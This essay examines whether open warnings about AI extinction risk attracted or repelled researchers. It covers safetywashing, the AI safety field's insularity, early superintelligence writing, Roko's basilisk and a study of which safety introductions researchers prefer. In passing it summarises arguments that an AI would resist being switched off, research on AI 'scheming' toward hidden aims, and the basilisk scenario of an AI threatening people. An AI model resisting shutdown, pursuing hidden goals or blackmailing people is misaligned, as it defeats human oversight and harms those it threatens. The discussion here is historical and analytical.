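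An accusation of safetywashing is hard to prove. A commenter on *Beware safety washing* pointed out that anyone can check a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. The post treated making a model less biased and hateful as a substitute for safety, but the commenter thought this work might be quite relevant to preventing harm later. A critic would have to know whether such work improves safety before calling it safetywashing.

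Being open about extinction risk does not prevent the practice either. Transformer applies the word to company leaders who warn that AI could be catastrophic, then present themselves as the responsible people who must build it before somebody worse does.

### Product safety under another name

In 2026 one critic described how some researchers who fear extinction drift towards commercial problems. They start out believing that superintelligence is the gravest risk, conclude that alignment is the most important work, and decide to practise on current systems. They end up testing and monitoring today's language models, much as a company's own safety staff would. The critic considered this work valuable but not neglected, since companies need it to sell their products. On this view, donors who want to prevent extinction should not pay for it.

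The critic compared it to charitable funding for safer self-driving cars, which would lead people to adopt the cars sooner. Likewise, better-behaved language models win more customers, whose money helps pay for more powerful models. This is one way the other recruits' work could do harm, as in the third row of the table. The size of the effect is unknown, and companies would do much of the work without charitable money.

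The same critic thought that talk of existential risk was also distorting research. A loosely argued paper framed around extinction could win more attention and funding than a rigorous paper about how language models work. So a field that rewards candour about extinction may attract people who have learned that mentioning it helps them, and funders will have as much trouble telling them from people who are sincerely worried as they had with the reticent recruits.

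### What a closed field loses

A field could try to prevent dilution by admitting only people who share its members' fears. According to Transformer, AI safety already comes close to doing this, and the field is worse for it. Many of its researchers train, find funding and publish within one small community, and some live with and date one another. Since January 2024 Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, has given more than $205 million to groups working on the transition to very powerful AI. When the same few people supply the money, the training and the criticism, they may mistake their agreement with one another for evidence that they are right.

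Researchers outside the community have complained of specific errors. According to Transformer, some language researchers are frustrated that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' internal mechanisms, engage too little with mainstream academic venues and so tend to reinvent existing methods. Another group compared research on "scheming", in which AI systems pursue hidden aims, with studies of ape language some fifty years ago. They warned that researchers who already fear rogue AI may read too much into ambiguous behaviour, and observed that a small set of overlapping authors had written most of the papers. In the worked example, the 190 people outside the core work might catch such mistakes, but the totals don't count this benefit.

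MIRI's history is a warning for Wentworth's plan to keep a new group of physicists mostly separate. MIRI's staff were very concerned about extinction, but one commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment*, who valued MIRI's research and had received its support, thought the institute had become something of an echo chamber and had paid too little attention to earlier work out of hubris.

Insularity also makes scientists harder to recruit. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' old wariness of the field to the suspicion people feel towards "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places, a common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

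Outside review also has problems, however. The publication Transformer reports that overworked computer science reviewers increasingly have ChatGPT do their reviews. Even the fastest conferences take about three months, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere.

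## Did the superintelligence writing of 2008–2014 attract or repel researchers?

The wariness Saphra described is old. Between 2008 and 2014, a researcher who wanted to know why anyone feared superintelligence had little to read beyond Eliezer Yudkowsky, Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, all of whom wrote about the fear openly. Whether their writing attracted or repelled scientists is therefore evidence about whether candour or strategic reticence recruits better.

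### What there was to read

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter appeared in an academic collection on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited. Yudkowsky told readers not to picture an AI as a sort of person, because a designed mind could have almost any goal. He also argued that an intelligence explosion might come with little warning and leave an AI's makers no chance to correct its goals.

In the same year Omohundro, a computer scientist, published a short paper on what he called basic AI drives, an early version of the argument from instrumental convergence. He argued that even a robot whose only goal was to play chess would resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off.

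Yudkowsky's online essays looked much less like scholarship. Between 2006 and 2009 he wrote hundreds of them, mostly about probability and errors of reasoning, which LessWrong members call the Sequences. From 2010 he also wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction that teaches similar habits of thought. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), published by Oxford University Press, covered many of the same fears and included chapters on how people might try to control a superintelligence and how each method could fail.

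### The public relations quarrel of 2010

In August 2010 Jonah Sinick, a graduate student in pure mathematics who wrote as multifoliaterose, accused Yudkowsky of driving away the people the cause most needed. He argued in *Existential Risk and Public Relations* that an advocate with little credibility can increase existential risk by speaking about it, even if everything the advocate says is true. His argument resembles Wildeford's later point about the halo effect, except that in Sinick's version the speaker's lack of credibility hurts the cause.

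His evidence came from graduate school, where he had met many clever people he wished would take existential risk seriously. Most of those who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find his claims credible. He gave no numbers, and he was describing mathematicians and their friends, not AI researchers.

Sinick objected to a remark Yudkowsky had made about what would happen if a meteorite hit him. Yudkowsky said that Michael Vassar, then the institute's president, would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety", and a colleague would have the job of recognising another Yudkowsky if one turned up. Sinick thought people heard this as a claim that Yudkowsky's work was worth more than almost anyone else's. Listeners could not check such a claim, and they dislike people who seem to be grabbing status. Because the remark was not about extinction, a speaker could accept this criticism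 and still say plainly that AI may kill everyone.

Sinick went further and wrote that donations to the institute probably did harm on balance. He urged donors to withhold their money until the staff became more careful. Carl Shulman, who worked with the institute, agreed that it had done some damage to the cause's reputation but thought its overall effect was good. Sinick understood Vassar to believe that anyone put off by remarks like Yudkowsky's was too irrational to be of use, but he wasn't sure and asked Vassar to clarify in public. If Sinick was right, Vassar was making an especially blunt form of the filter argument and dismissing the mathematicians Sinick hoped to reach.

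One person who replied thought Sinick had understated the problem. This reader was open to contrarian ideas and cared little about academic respectability, so should have been an easy convert. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson had convinced the reader that the world neglected existential risks from technology. But the reader kept noticing "red flags" in the community, above all its treatment of a member called Roko that summer, and wondered whether to go on commenting there.

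Two commenters applied the same published checklists of cult traits to LessWrong. One concluded that it was likely a cult, and the other that it probably wasn't. Another commenter admired Yudkowsky but thought the work on safe AI depended far too much on him, since nobody in other fields expects one person to solve a hard open problem. A supporter agreed that this was neither normal nor good, but said there was not yet a field to share the work.

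The remedy also drew the objection that if Yudkowsky had kept his grander claims to himself, donors would have asked what he really thought, and the institute might have lost supporters whom those claims had attracted. Sinick answered that organisations commonly disclose some things only when asked.

In October, in *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, he admitted that he had told the institute to take more care over public relations and then taken too little himself. He had started posting during the institute's annual conference, when the staff were too busy to answer. He had criticised without praising, and had announced, before giving his reasons, that he expected Yudkowsky's project to fail. Many readers took him for an enemy. Long conversations with Shulman then persuaded him that he had misunderstood some of the institute's policies and had not known about some of its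 better work.

In February 2014 he added a note to the original post, saying that he had relied on a "somewhat unrepresentative picture" of the institute. He said his concerns had been legitimate but less important than he had believed, and that they no longer applied to MIRI. He did not withdraw his account of how an advocate's reputation affects a cause, or say that the mathematicians had changed their minds.

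### A sympathetic donor who was not convinced

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed Jasen Murray and others at the institute on its behalf. He already agreed with them that an AI with the wrong goals could end humanity and that building a safe one first would be enormously valuable. He still did not want to endorse the institute, because he saw no sign that it had the right people or the right approach.

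Karnofsky admitted he knew little about AI research, so he looked at how better-qualified people behaved. The famous ones mostly ignored the institute's arguments. Those he knew personally and trusted most on the subject disagreed with the institute for much the same reasons he did. Many impressive people had spoken at its conference, but few explicitly endorsed both its mission and its ability to carry it out.

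The institute's staff named two backers. Peter Thiel, the venture capitalist, had given $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 the institute had raised in the past year. Jaan Tallinn had spent several days looking around the San Francisco Bay Area for a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas, and had become a donor when he couldn't find one. Both men had made their names in technology companies, not in AI research. The staff's closest example of success among researchers was that Google had hired a friend of the community for its AGI team and might soon hire another.

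Karnofsky wanted to see achievements such as patents, commercial products, and publications outside philosophy. He said that if the institute really understood AI better than other people, it ought to be able to improve something harmless like speech recognition or translation. The staff were trying to publish in academic journals, partly for the prestige, but they balked at this suggestion because they feared that useful discoveries about AI would help somebody build a dangerous system sooner.

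To earn credit with machine learning researchers, in Hollander's sense, the institute would have had to build better systems and so contribute to the technology it feared. Softer language about extinction would not have helped with Karnofsky, who did not dispute the extinction claim and was waiting for results.

### The message or the messenger

In *Facing AI extinction*, an April 2023 comment piece for New Scientist, the machine learning researcher David Krueger recalls that before deep learning took off in 2012, he already knew the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown. He set it aside, partly because he did not expect human-level AI in his lifetime and partly because he assumed that researchers had good reasons not to worry.

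After ten years in the field, Krueger concluded that researchers dismissed concerns about superintelligence mainly for cultural and historical reasons. After the field's earlier disappointments, most researchers had by 2012 narrowed their ambitions to particular tasks and stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in copying human intelligence. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers dismissed them as ignorant and their worries as science fiction. Krueger found that the researchers often did not know the arguments behind these worries.

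If Krueger is right, many researchers rejected the writing of 2008 to 2014 without reading it, and Yudkowsky would have gained little by being more tactful, because he would still have been an outsider predicting human-level AI. But people can learn of an author's reputation without reading the author's work, so Krueger's account is compatible with the kind of damage Sinick described.

Researchers who did read Yudkowsky could find reasons to doubt him. Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, collected some in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, most of which he wrote after Yudkowsky suggested in 2022 that humanity's best remaining hope was to "die with dignity". In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that world-changing nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and would probably wipe people out unless superintelligence came first. In 2001 his institute expected its own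 AI to surpass human beings between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". It also announced a new programming language, Flare, as a great leap forward. Ten years later, its staff told Karnofsky that Yudkowsky had dropped Flare because he decided it solved the wrong problem.

Garfinkel's most relevant example for machine learning researchers is Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement using a few new insights to write an AI clever enough to reprogram itself. When Hanson pressed him on how large the effect would be, he allowed that economic output might grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and data, and later progress has used vast quantities of both. How suddenly AI might improve itself is still disputed, but the AI Yudkowsky described did not look much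 like anything machine learning researchers were building.

Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and said that a full survey of Yudkowsky's predictions would look better. Yudkowsky had also disowned his work from before 2003. Some critics of Garfinkel's post replied that anyone who opens up a new subject will make mistakes that people who never make bold claims avoid. Garfinkel worried that exaggerated confidence in doom makes the community look irrational or cultish, so that good people stay away or leave. That is plausible, but he had no figures for how many had done so.

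Some of the field's own members were also critical. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR AI in 2024, an interviewer asked 17 safety experts what mistakes their movement had made. Nine said it had relied too much on abstract arguments, chiefly those in Yudkowsky's essays and in *Superintelligence*. Alex Turner objected to Bostrom's claim that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, inherently produces a system that cares only about its reward. Jamie Bernardi pointed out that modern AI gets its power from huge amounts of training data, whereas the older writers had expected a machine to reason its way to general intelligence from first principles.

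Only four of the 17 complained that some advocates pushed views that were too extreme or weird. They mostly meant recent behaviour, such as Yudkowsky's certainty of disaster and the protests of the campaign group PauseAI. Two more disliked the community's jargon and science-fiction vocabulary. Krueger, also among the 17, thought advocates had been too afraid to use sensational phrases like "AI might take over".

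The interviewer warned against treating these counts as votes, because they include only the people who happened to raise a point. Everyone in the sample took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available to answer the criticism. Still, these experts raised abstraction more than twice as often as weirdness. If abstraction also put off researchers in 2010, the solution was to run experiments, but Evan Hubinger told the interviewer that the early theorists could hardly have run many, because they had no capable general-purpose models to test.

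### Whom the writing brought in

Two eminent AI researchers, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, took the early arguments seriously almost at once. The third edition of their standard university textbook on AI, which came out around the end of 2009, discusses both Yudkowsky's chapter and Omohundro's paper. Students around the world could read the argument in an assigned book a few months before Sinick wrote that Yudkowsky was putting clever people off. Russell and Norvig cited the academic chapter but not the essays, which fits Gwern's advice to put strange content in a plain form.

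The best data on who entered the field come from a 2020 Open Philanthropy survey of 217 people who were doing, or might do, work that it considered important for humanity's long-term future. That work includes much besides AI. The respondents rated how much each of 34 organisations, pieces of writing and discussion groups had helped or hindered them in doing good. Open Philanthropy gave 1 point for a slight help, 3 for a help and 10 for a big help, and subtracted the same amounts for hindrances.

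On several such measures, writing accounted for about 20–30% of the benefit people reported, organisations for 60–70%, and discussion groups for the rest. When the survey team also counted direct contact with particular people, writing's share fell to about 15%, half the share for personal contact. But Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the philosopher Peter Singer mattered more to respondents through their writing alone than some entire organisations did.

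The survey also provides slight evidence of the repulsion that Sinick described. Ten of the 34 items came from the rationalist community, the circle around LessWrong, and on average these drew more negative feelings than the others, even when they had done a lot of good overall. But respondents seldom said that anything had hindered them, and for nearly all of the items hindrances made up less than a tenth of the points.

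Open Philanthropy had picked these people because it thought highly of their prospects, so the survey could not have reached anyone who read Yudkowsky in 2010 and decided to have nothing more to do with the subject. The respondents' median age was 20 when they first encountered effective altruism or related ideas such as Bostrom's, and more than a quarter were 18 or younger. Karnofsky, by contrast, described established experts who ignored the institute, and Sinick described graduate students. The same writing may have failed to attract either group but attracted undergraduates who had no research programme to defend and later became researchers.

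The books and essays often reached people indirectly. In Open Philanthropy's survey, 36% of first encounters involved someone the respondent knew. A surprising number of respondents were introduced by the blog Wait But Why, whose post on superintelligence drew on Bostrom and Kurzweil. More people named a class at school or university than named Bostrom's work. All but one of those classes were in philosophy, so the survey found almost nobody who had come in through the argument's inclusion in a computer science textbook.

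The early writing had its greatest effect when curious students could find little else to read. LessWrong was an important way into effective altruism in those years, and one of the first surveys of effective altruists found it among the three most common ways of hearing about the movement. By 2020 newcomers were arriving by other routes. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 17.1% of those who got involved that year had first heard of effective altruism from someone they knew, 16.5% from 80,000 Hours and 15.2% from podcasts.

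Some safety researchers have described what drew them to the field, though most credit work written after 2014. Habryka collected their tributes in 2024 for an appeal to fund LessWrong, so he had reason to choose favorable ones. John Wentworth recalled that a series of illustrated posts by MIRI researchers in 2018 was the first thing he had read on alignment that seemed to address the right questions. Hubinger said that a LessWrong guide to Paul Christiano's research plans was a major reason he came to work on them.

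Habryka also wrote that learning the field from public material in 2017 was practically impossible or took more than 200 hours. Newcomers had to talk to a few researchers around MIRI and Christiano. A scientist alarmed by *Superintelligence* in 2014 would therefore have had trouble finding out what to do next. Some of the people who lost interest may have accepted the warning but found no research they could do about it. The 2016 list of concrete research problems was meant to fill that gap.

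A bleak message could still recruit people later. Wentworth wrote that one LessWrong post might be the main reason most newcomers took up alignment between April 2022 and April 2023. Many told him that they hadn't realised how dire things looked, or had assumed that MIRI had the problem under control. This was his impression from occasional conversations, and ChatGPT's release in the middle of that period may also have drawn people in.

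### Readers who built it instead

Someone who becomes convinced that superintelligence is possible and will decide humanity's future may conclude that careful people should build it first. Readers who reacted this way were neither repelled by the writing nor recruited to safety research, at least not in the sense its authors intended.

DeepMind is the better-documented case. According to DT Next, Yudkowsky introduced its founders to Thiel in 2010, and Thiel became its first major investor. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Shane Legg, one of the founders, has said that concern about AI safety was a large part of his motivation.

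Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had evidently been looking for a way to reach Thiel and might have found one without Yudkowsky. He told the New York Times that he had prepared for a year to meet Thiel. Knowing that Thiel loved chess, he went to a party at Thiel's house and talked about why the bishop and the knight have different strengths although players value them equally. According to Business Insider, Thiel agreed to see the founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million. Tallinn, the institute's other prominent backer, invested only in later rounds and ended up with roughly 1% of the company.

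The evidence about OpenAI comes mostly from its chief executive, Sam Altman. On 3 February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people in the field interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when AGI was far outside the Overton window, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize.

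Altman may have meant this partly as a taunt. Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter, treats it as his reply to an exchange two months earlier in which Yudkowsky had more or less blamed him and his peers for humanity's coming end. Yudkowsky did not regard OpenAI as an achievement. Digital Wala India's *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) reports that he recalled crying alone late at night after its founding and thinking, "We will not rise above." Altman's statement about DeepMind fits the other evidence, which makes his statement about OpenAI easier to believe. Many journalists have repeated the remark, as in The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, but they quote Altman without confirming what he said.

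In his appeal, Habryka made the broader claim that ideas from LessWrong had clearly and heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. He offered this as proof that the site reaches people who matter. But he thought the wider community around it had probably done good and harm on about the same scale, and he couldn't say which was greater.

Five of the 17 experts in FAR AI's interviews thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad. Daniel Filan asked what people would think if the three biggest oil companies had been founded by people who were extremely worried about climate change. Bernardi thought OpenAI might have done good overall, because ChatGPT let the public see what AI could do and made politicians pay attention. The companies have also paid for a lot of safety research. OpenAI scored well in the Open Philanthropy survey,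 largely because its own employees said working there had increased the good they could do and the survey team rated those employees' careers highly.

This possibility complicates the choice between candour and reticence. An advocate who explains why superintelligence would be dangerous has to explain that it would be powerful, and an ambitious listener may find the power more interesting than the danger. Leaving out extinction helps only if the advocate stops discussing superintelligence altogether and talks about problems such as classifiers on snowy roads. Otherwise, it makes the problem worse. Critics revived the charge against MIRI in the 2026 exchange between Alexander and Bensinger.

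### The missing readers

Nobody knows how many researchers the early writing repelled. Suppose 1,000 researchers read an essay and 20 join the field. A survey of the field would find 20 grateful readers, but it wouldn't show whether the other 980 forgot the essay or came to despise its subject. People who walked away had no reason to say so. Sinick's mathematicians are anonymous, and Alexander later won back the readers who told him that MIRI had put them off.

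Researchers' reactions would be hard to interpret even with a full count, because the writing varied in several ways. Gwern's comparison of Bostrom with Yudkowsky mixed style with prestige. *Superintelligence* also came out six years after Yudkowsky's chapter and two years after the breakthrough in deep learning, which may explain some of any warmer reception. Omohundro is a fairer comparison with Yudkowsky, since he reached a similar conclusion in the same year and was a computer scientist writing in a conventional form. Both appeared in the same textbook, which suggests that AI researchers would consider Yudkowsky's argument when he presented it as scholarship. But one textbook is a small sample, and its two authors may have been unusually open-minded.

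It is also unclear what would have happened without the superintelligence writing of 2008–2014. Alan Turing had warned long before that machines might take control, but few of his successors built a research field around that warning. Someone else might have raised the concern more tactfully in 2010, or nobody might have raised it until AI systems became alarming.

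## What Roko's basilisk cost the cause

In the summer of 2010 a LessWrong member called Roko argued that a future AI might punish people who knew about it but had not helped to build it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject. The argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance, because learning of it supposedly puts a person in danger. Most members rejected it, but writers have since used it as an example of what people who fear superintelligence believe.

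### The argument

Roko relied on a dispute in decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. In the version on LessWrong's wiki page about the basilisk, each gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so the standard theory, causal decision theory, recommends it. But two exact copies of one player would make the same choice, so they can only get $10 each or $1 each, and cooperating looks wiser. Yudkowsky had proposed an alternative, timeless decision theory, under which players who know enough about each other's reasoning can cooperate even when separated in time.

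Roko noticed that the same reasoning might allow threats. Suppose Alice is alive now, and Bob is a machine that somebody will build later. Bob is programmed to reward Alice if she left him money and to harm her if she didn't. If she knows the program exactly and is certain that Bob will exist, she seems to have a reason to leave him money.

Roko then put a superintelligence in Bob's place. Yudkowsky had suggested that a safe AI should pursue what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. Such an AI would want to exist as soon as possible, because it could do so much good. Roko reasoned that it might therefore have committed itself to punishing people who knew about existential risk but did not give all their disposable income to reducing it. It would be most likely to target people who had thought about the argument, since they could best predict its behaviour. Roko called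 this unjust and concluded that nobody should build the kind of AI Yudkowsky had described.

### Why most readers rejected it

Commenters objected that the AI would gain nothing by carrying out the threat. By the time it existed, people would already have donated or not, and punishing them would use up resources without changing what they had done.

Yudkowsky thought this objection held under causal decision theory but did not settle the matter, because a theory that lets agents keep promises against their immediate interest might also let them carry out threats against it. Another obstacle, he wrote, was that nobody on Earth knew enough about a future AI to be in Alice's position, even if they were trying to get themselves blackmailed. He also argued that the AI would do best if people believed the threat and it never had to carry it out, just as a player in the prisoner's dilemma does best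 by winning the other's cooperation and then defecting.

People can also adopt a policy of refusing blackmail, which removes the reason to threaten them. Yudkowsky illustrated a similar policy with a puzzle in which two players get nothing unless they agree on how to divide some money. Suppose the first player demands $6 when $5 would be fair. If the second agrees slightly less than five times in six, the first gets slightly less than $5 on average and gains nothing by demanding more. When the wiki page was written, nobody had formally worked out how a rational agent could always avoid blackmail, but nobody had shown that an agent following Yudkowsky's theory would give in to it either.

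A scientist can reject all of Roko's reasoning and still fear extinction, because the standard argument for that fear does not depend on an unusual decision theory.

### The deletion

Roko published the post on 23 July 2010, according to a 2026 copy of Wikipedia's article *Roko's basilisk*. He wrote that the idea had given one person at the Singularity Institute terrible nightmares. Yudkowsky called him an idiot and told him, in capital letters, not to think about blackmailing superintelligences in enough detail to give them a motive. He added that he doubted anyone knew enough to do so. Then he deleted the post and all the comments and kept the subject off the site for several years.

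Yudkowsky later explained on Reddit that he had never thought Roko's version was right, but had feared that somebody might find a variant that worked. Since reading about one could only hurt people, he saw no reason to leave the post up. He was indignant that Roko believed the idea could endanger its readers and had published it anyway. But he admitted that he had "very foolishly" yelled at Roko and had not made clear that he disagreed with him.

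If this account is accurate, Yudkowsky deleted the post to protect readers from an idea, not to win over scientists by seeming moderate, so the deletion was not strategic reticence. His reply in capital letters also suggests that he was not worried about appearances.

The ban soon disrupted other discussions. In late 2010, a LessWrong member posted *Best career models for doing research?*, asking for advice on research careers that might help save the world. One commenter recommended working with a top university group and warned that most people on LessWrong knew little about the past 20 years of progress in machine learning. This was good advice for a future safety researcher, but other commenters were soon discussing the banned post. One had mentioned it and asked to be told if the comment went too far, then found the comment removed without notice. Another called the silent removals "kinda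 creepy".

That December one user boasted of retaliating by making human extinction slightly more likely. A critic replied in *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours* that, if this was true, the user had killed about 6,790 people on average because someone deleted a blog post. The figure is about a millionth of the world's population at the time.

### How the story spread

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added the story to an article about LessWrong on RationalWiki, a site that criticises pseudoscience. The editor took Yudkowsky's reaction to mean that people on LessWrong believed the argument. Members could not discuss the argument on their own forum, so RationalWiki remained the main source of information about it for several years.

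In July 2014 David Auerbach wrote about the basilisk in Slate under the headline "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". He said at least some LessWrong members held all the beliefs that would make it dangerous to them. He also quoted a friend who thought believing in it might be a "referendum on autism". Business Insider's version ended with the moral that people had better help the robots improve the world, or the robots would kill them.

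Later that year the webcomic xkcd showed an AI that wanted to stay in its box, and used a hidden caption to mock people who worried about the basilisk. LessWrong members discussed the damage in *xkcd on the AI box experiment*. One searched for LessWrong and the basilisk and found RationalWiki at the top, with nothing from Yudkowsky on the first page of results. Another regretted that when a comic with a huge audience raised the dangers of superintelligence, the conversation got stuck on the basilisk again.

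Yudkowsky had also recently banned people from a LessWrong group on Facebook, including several who had discussed the Slate article. He said he had removed everyone he saw making stupid comments, not only those mocking the basilisk. One person he banned had spent months wondering what they had done wrong.

The story then reached people who had never heard of LessWrong. The Conversation credited the basilisk with bringing Elon Musk and the musician Grimes together. IFLScience focused its retelling on the ban. In *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), a blogger described it as "basically a meme" for mocking LessWrong or technology enthusiasts in general, but admitted that it was unclear how seriously LessWrong had taken it.

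Some recent coverage is darker. Wikipedia's article connects the basilisk with the Zizians, a small group that grew out of the rationalist community and became notorious in 2025, when prosecutors charged several of its associates over killings. In July 2026 a blogger quoted the critic Carl Brown on the basilisk in *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*. Brown granted that some people who fear AI reject every version of the basilisk, but thought the story showed what powers rationalists ascribe to superintelligence. He also repeated Slate's claim that Roko had given several LessWrong users nightmares, though the comment by Roko that Yudkowsky answered in 2010 mentions only one person.

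Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (September 2026) opens with the basilisk, calls it popular among "hyper-rationalists, futurists, effective altruists", and then calls these people the most exhausting humans who ever lived. Sixteen years after the deletion, a general reader could still first hear of them through an argument that most of them had rejected.

### What the retellings got wrong

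Rob Bensinger tried to correct the record in 2015 in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*. He wrote that anyone with a few points on LessWrong could publish there, so Roko's post did not show that anyone else agreed with it. Other members had promptly rejected its main claims. Auerbach described LessWrong users as "freaked out" but did not establish how many, if any, believed the argument.

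Bensinger also denied that Roko had been trying to raise money. Many retellings present the basilisk as a version of Pascal's wager, in which people should donate to AI research in case a future AI punishes them for refusing, but Roko had drawn the opposite conclusion. When a commenter said that threats of torture would send a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side. Bensinger thought the retellings confused a conditional statement with an argument. Someone who says "if we build this AI, it will punish people who don't donate" may be arguing for donating or against building the AI. Bensinger knew of no one who had used the basilisk to ask for money, and thought later writers had copied the fundraising claim from RationalWiki.

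Bensinger was defending his own community, and a commenter also thanked him for the wiki page, so the two accounts are probably not independent. The belief that some members were frightened had some basis. One person at the institute had nightmares, and after the deletion some members who had read the post urged others not to look for it. The essayist Gwern thought that only a few members took it very seriously. Even RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk*, in a 2021 copy, attributes belief in it to "some denizens of LessWrong" and does not accuse Yudkowsky of endorsing it.

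Outsiders also had reason to think that Yudkowsky believed Roko's argument. In his original comment, he wrote that Roko had potentially given superintelligences a stronger motive to do extremely evil things. He didn't explain until years later that he meant other variants of the argument. Until the ban ended, nobody could rebut Roko's argument where curious readers would look for a rebuttal.

### Whether it drove scientists away

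The clearest evidence of harm comes from LessWrong's own readers in August 2010. In the comments on *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, the sympathetic reader who had noticed "red flags" called the affair an "extreme PR disaster". They thought a newcomer who heard about it would be irrational not to suspect a cult, unless the newcomer had also seen a lot of the site's best work. They also counted Roko's departure as a loss, because he was one of the few members who could write appealingly for outsiders. Another commenter agreed, and had lowered their estimate of the Singularity Institute's chances of success. This commenter had seriously considered whether Yudkowsky had gone crazy, but stayed because they had known the site long enough to be convinced that most members were sane.

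Both were reacting to how Yudkowsky had treated Roko and his post, and neither complained that LessWrong had allowed speculation about vengeful machines. They also disagreed with others about how far the news had spread. One commenter doubted that anyone at the institute's annual conference had heard of the deletion unless they read LessWrong regularly. Another had dismissed the quarrel as confusing rather than outrageous.

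None of these people identified themselves as machine learning researchers, and no machine learning researcher seems to have said publicly that the basilisk put them off AI safety. The wiki page suggests that ideas like Roko's may drive away conventional computer scientists, but names none. The closest to a scientist's view comes from Ilya Shpitser, an academic who studies causal inference, in the 2014 discussion of xkcd. He thought MIRI had to overcome the impression that it was a "weirdo cult". He advised its members to say simply that the deletion had been an overreaction, that it is sensible to remove material that makes people anxious, and that serious research lies behind the thought experiment, as quantum mechanics lies behind Schrödinger's cat. He expected the problem to go away within ten years if MIRI published enough real work, or at least to shrink until people saw its staff as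 eccentric academics.

Shpitser's advice fits Hollander's theory of earned credit. It also suggests that the basilisk did the most harm when researchers had little else to judge the field by. A researcher in 2026 can read hundreds of technical papers on alignment and hear colleagues discuss extinction, so an old story about a forum probably matters less, though it may still matter to a student who hears it before reading the papers.

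In the late 2010 discussion of careers, Roko wrote that he had gone to the institute and to Oxford to learn more and had ended up "seriously disappointed" after five years. But he blamed human selfishness and the poor odds of making any difference, not the deletion.

### The price of speculation and the price of suppression

Advocates of reticence can argue that a movement that wants scientists to take it seriously should not work out its strangest ideas in public. The wiki page uses the basilisk to illustrate Wildeford's weirdness points because the basilisk combines superintelligence with unusual decision theories. The basilisk also shows that one member's speculation can affect the whole community's reputation. A researcher who looks up a recruiter's community may find it within minutes, even if the recruiter never mentions it.

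This is a reason to keep the case for AI safety separate from other odd ideas, but a weak reason to keep quiet about extinction. Soares asks advocates to voice only fears they hold, and almost none of them fear the basilisk. The writer Ozy Frantz, whom the wiki page quotes, also objected to withholding unusual opinions until later, for much the same reason as Grace.

Advocates of openness blame the ban. If Yudkowsky had left the post and its rebuttals up, Roko's argument might have been just one of the forum's many rejected ideas. Bensinger thought Yudkowsky's approach made little sense. If the idea could be repaired into something dangerous, Yudkowsky should not have drawn attention to it by shouting in public, and if it couldn't, he had no reason to keep banning it. The wiki page also quotes advice from a paper on hazardous information that the best response is often to do nothing.

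A commenter on Bensinger's post pointed out that people hear about censorship only when it fails, so it might work 99 times in 100, with the basilisk as the exception. The same could be true of recruiters who kept their stranger beliefs to themselves, since nobody would have noticed the ones who succeeded.

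## What machine learning researchers say persuades them

Advocates had mostly relied on their own impressions of what scientists would tolerate. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers. Gates then ran a small study with Collin Burns in which researchers rated introductions to AI safety.

### Eight introductions to AI risk

For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) picked authors at random from three leading machine learning conferences of 2021. About 28 of them went through the same eight pieces, which took roughly three and a half hours at the suggested pace. They rated each piece from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

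Three of the eight pieces were Steinhardt's posts, Bowman's appeal to language researchers, and a talk by Gates about the interviews. The other five were by Stuart Russell, John Schulman of OpenAI, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The table lists each piece's session and its rank on the three ratings combined.

| Author | Subject | Session | Overall place |
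|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | How AI changes in kind as it grows | 2 | 1 |
| Gates | What AI researchers think of the risk | 6 | 2= |
| Bowman | Why language researchers should work on safety | 1 | 2= |
| Schulman | Frequent arguments about alignment | 7 | 4= |
| Russell | Myths about the danger of AI | 1 | 4= |
| Christiano | Research directions in alignment | 5 | 6 |
| Cotra | Why alignment could be hard with deep learning | 4 | 7 |
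| Carlsmith | Existential risk from AI that seeks power | 3 | 8 |

Steinhardt came first on every rating, and Carlsmith came last or joint last. Researchers' average rating for liking was 5.7 for Steinhardt and 5.4 for Gates. One reader calculated that if researchers liked the two equally, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 29% of the time, so Steinhardt's lead over Gates is weak evidence of a preference.

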